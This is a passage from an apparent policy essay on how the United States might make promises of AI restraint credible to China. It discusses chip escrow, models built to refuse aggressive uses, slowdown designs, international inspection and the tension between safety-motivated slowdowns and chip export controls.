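An escrow might make a promise of restraint believable to a rival. In an escrow, a third party holds property that one side forfeits if it breaks an agreement. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States would keep the use of the chips, the arrangement could last indefinitely. Money in escrow would eventually have to be returned, and an aggressive leader could wait until then to attack.

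It is unclear how many chips would be enough. A country able to dominate its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

### Removing the option to attack

A state could try to make an attack impossible instead of expensive, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower a rival, such as designing new weapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask. As a modest start, developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how they want their models to behave.

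The same idea could apply to weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version is a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace, since it only has to detect its own location. An active shield has to determine who started the war, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false information.

A rival that trusted a foreclosure guarantee could stop worrying about American intentions, but such a guarantee would be hard to trust. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Even if they could, anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would have to check every powerful model it knew about and make sure there were no others, perhaps by tracking chips across the United States.

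Even a model whose guarantee held might help invent a dangerous technology or train a successor without the guarantee. Developers could try to build models that help train only successors bound by the same rules. But if people later found the rules were wrong, they might be unable to change them.

### A certain lead and an uncertain one

Patell and Guest think a credible promise of restraint is difficult if the rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample the rival, though a great deal of policy work combined with technical breakthroughs might make one possible. They are more hopeful about the case they consider realistic, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the Americans will get it, or that they would use it to trample anyone.

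These doubts reduce how much the United States has to do to reassure its rival. Suppose the rival gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, each assuming the ones before it. Their product is a 6% chance of domination, slightly above the 5% limit in the earlier example. If the United States can lower the last probability from 0.4 to 0.3, the chance of domination falls to 4.5% and the rival has no reason to attack. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would take a cut from 0.4 to 0.05 in that probability to reach the limit.

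The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. Weak signals can therefore be worth sending, although some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons developed with powerful AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on their way.

### Five designs for slowing down

A slowdown limits how powerful the leader becomes, whereas the promise in *Demonstrating Restraint* only limits how the leader uses its power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes pacing in the United States alone from pacing internationally. A rival can still ask whether a leader interested only in advantage would make the same offer. It will also want to know how a slowdown would change the gap between the countries and whether it can verify that the slowdown is happening.

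| Design | What an advantage-seeking leader would do | What the rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze for all | Propose it readily, because it would stay ahead | Almost nothing about motives |
| Slowdown within the lead | Accept a short one, but speed up before the rival came close | Little at first, more as the lead shrinks |
| Unilateral stop | Refuse, unless it had to stop or could cheat | The leader probably does not want a lock-in, but may be weak or lying |
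| Slowdown with foreign inspection | Resist, unless it could hide work or learn more than it revealed | The slowdown is probably real |
| Slowdown with shared benefits | Promise to share later, or share only what would not help the rival compete | A good deal, if valuable sharing starts at once |

In November 2026 Anthropic gave a small example of slowing down without giving up a lead. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and barred new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead.

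But Beijing could not learn much from the delay, though it may have been sincere. The delay did not necessarily reduce the American lead, because Anthropic's competitors did not have to wait. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic also wanted the time partly to protect its model's weights better, which a company interested only in staying ahead would want too. The waiting period was far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wanted Congress to require, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*.

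A unilateral stop would be much stronger evidence, which is partly why leaders avoid it. Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether that condition had been met, so a company with no intention of stopping could write the same thing.

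Even a leader that really stops must decide whether to keep its laboratories ready. If it does, the rival can see that it stopped voluntarily but also that it could start again. Dismantling them would remove the fear of a restart, but would make it harder for a later rival to tell whether the leader had ever been able to continue.

Foreign inspection addresses the suspicion of cheating most directly. The evaluators inside Anthropic may satisfy Americans, but Beijing has little reason to trust people admitted by an American company unless Chinese experts can check their work. The danger is that inspectors would carry secrets home. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of helping a rival or revealing secrets varies across safety research, and that work on verification methods and shared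 protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, shows one way to limit the risk that inspections expose secrets. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own, and the two sides agreed on the sensors in advance. Inspectors of AI data centres might similarly use instruments that both sides had examined. These would show whether a large training run was under way but not how it worked.

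Shared benefits give the rival something to gain from a slowdown, but the leader may prefer to share whatever least reduces its advantage. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Even a hostile United States might have shared them, because both countries were safer if neither had an accident. Sharing computing power or advanced models would be more convincing, but it could also help the rival catch up. A promise to share later would be weak for the same reason as Reagan's offer to share missile defences, because a future government would have to keep it.

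Inspection and sharing therefore look more promising than a freeze alone, but they require more from the leading power. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, argues that the stronger country usually moves first and that both should begin with unilateral steps that require little sacrifice. Such steps may get talks going, but a hostile government can take them too. Freeman rated even pursuing an agreement on military AI as politically risky for Washington, because Congress had supported the export controls for years and Trump could look soft on China.

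### When a rival cannot tell what the signal is about

Countries can agree on some issues and conflict on others, so a rival has to work out which issue motivates an action. Yoder's example is China's push for control of the South China Sea. China might want natural resources, military power, control of shipping or recognition of its national identity. The United States would worry far more about military power and shipping than about the other two. China therefore has a reason to cite national identity whatever its real aim, so American officials can't rely on that explanation.

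Chip controls put Beijing in much the same position. Washington might restrict chips because it fears dangerous AI, which Chinese scientists fear too, or because it wants to hold back China's economy and armed forces. A government with the hostile aim would still talk about safety. When one person calls for both a slowdown and tighter controls, Beijing's suspicion of the controls makes it suspicious of the slowdown too. CSET warns more generally that sending several signals at once can have contradictory effects.

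The problem is smaller when two countries bargain openly over interests they know to conflict. Each then gains by admitting what it cares about most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. Similarly, an American government might do better if it admitted that some chip controls protect its lead and bargained over those separately, instead of defending every control as a safety measure.

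### Whether to separate safety from chip controls

Critics think the combination defeats its own purpose. The Global Times argued that restricting China could make global AI governance harder, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea that governments could steer AI development by restricting computing hardware, and says that China gradually became the main target. If this history is right, Chinese readers have already seen one proposal for governing AI become a way to hold their country back.

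Some Americans want looser chip controls for reasons unrelated to reassurance. A piece published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls might fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, objected, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

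Supporters of the export controls think they give the United States room to be cautious. In January 2025, after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American ones in some respects, Amodei called the controls "even more existentially important" and said they kept democracies at the forefront. Feith (2026), who told a Senate committee in June that America had to win the AI race, was worried about smuggling and loopholes. If the United States stopped alone, dropping the controls could let China catch up even sooner. Dropping them would also strengthen Trump's complaint that a slowdown helps China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that complaint alongside European governments' view that halting AI was not an option.

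The supporters' case is weaker if the lead is already comfortable, and Alberto thought that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance. Their argument also supports having a lead, but it does not show that the leader must ask for tighter controls at the same time as a slowdown.

The critics are right about what Beijing will believe, and the supporters are right that no American government will accept a slowdown if it expects to lose its lead as a result. But Washington has options between tightening the controls and abolishing them. It could leave them unchanged while proposing a slowdown, which would at least avoid adding a new reason for suspicion. It could also offer to relax particular controls as inspectors confirmed that both countries had slowed down.

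The nuclear agreement with Iran suggests how such an offer might protect the leader. If one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Chip controls could return the same way, but chips that had already reached China would stay there. Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be easier to reverse, because American firms could cut off access. However, in his September essay Amodei called for a crackdown on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan reported. China might also refuse to depend on computers that Washington could switch off.

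### The objection that no signal is enough

Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of each other, would consider most of these proposals futile. Their case is stronger in AI because both power and intentions can change. If China gave up its own programme because of an American promise, its survival would depend on future presidents keeping that promise.

Yoder accepts that reassurance is harder than showing a willingness to fight, but argues that it is possible. Some signals are partly credible even when power is shifting, and the country receiving them can make them more so. If that country takes limited precautions whatever the other side does, a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. For instance, China could keep developing its own chips during an AI slowdown. American offers of restraint would then be less likely to be a trick to stop that work, provided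 Washington did not treat the chips as proof of bad faith.

Patell and Guest reply that a rival needs only enough confidence not to start a war, rather than certainty, and that many rivals will never have been close to starting one. This reply works well for their promise, where the rival has to refrain from attacking, but less well for a joint slowdown, where the rival has to give something up and so needs more trust.

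The Cold War also counts against the objection. Freeman points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited some deployments and kept their agreements. But she adds that they had reached rough military parity, had been frightened by the Cuban Missile Crisis, and both saw Mao's China as a possible threat. The United States and China share no equivalent conditions today.

The objection is weakest against a slowdown that narrows the gap. China would be safer three months behind than six and a half, whether or not Washington meant well, so Beijing should welcome the change even if it looked only at power. But by the same reasoning, the United States should refuse to slow down, because it can't be sure of China's intentions either.
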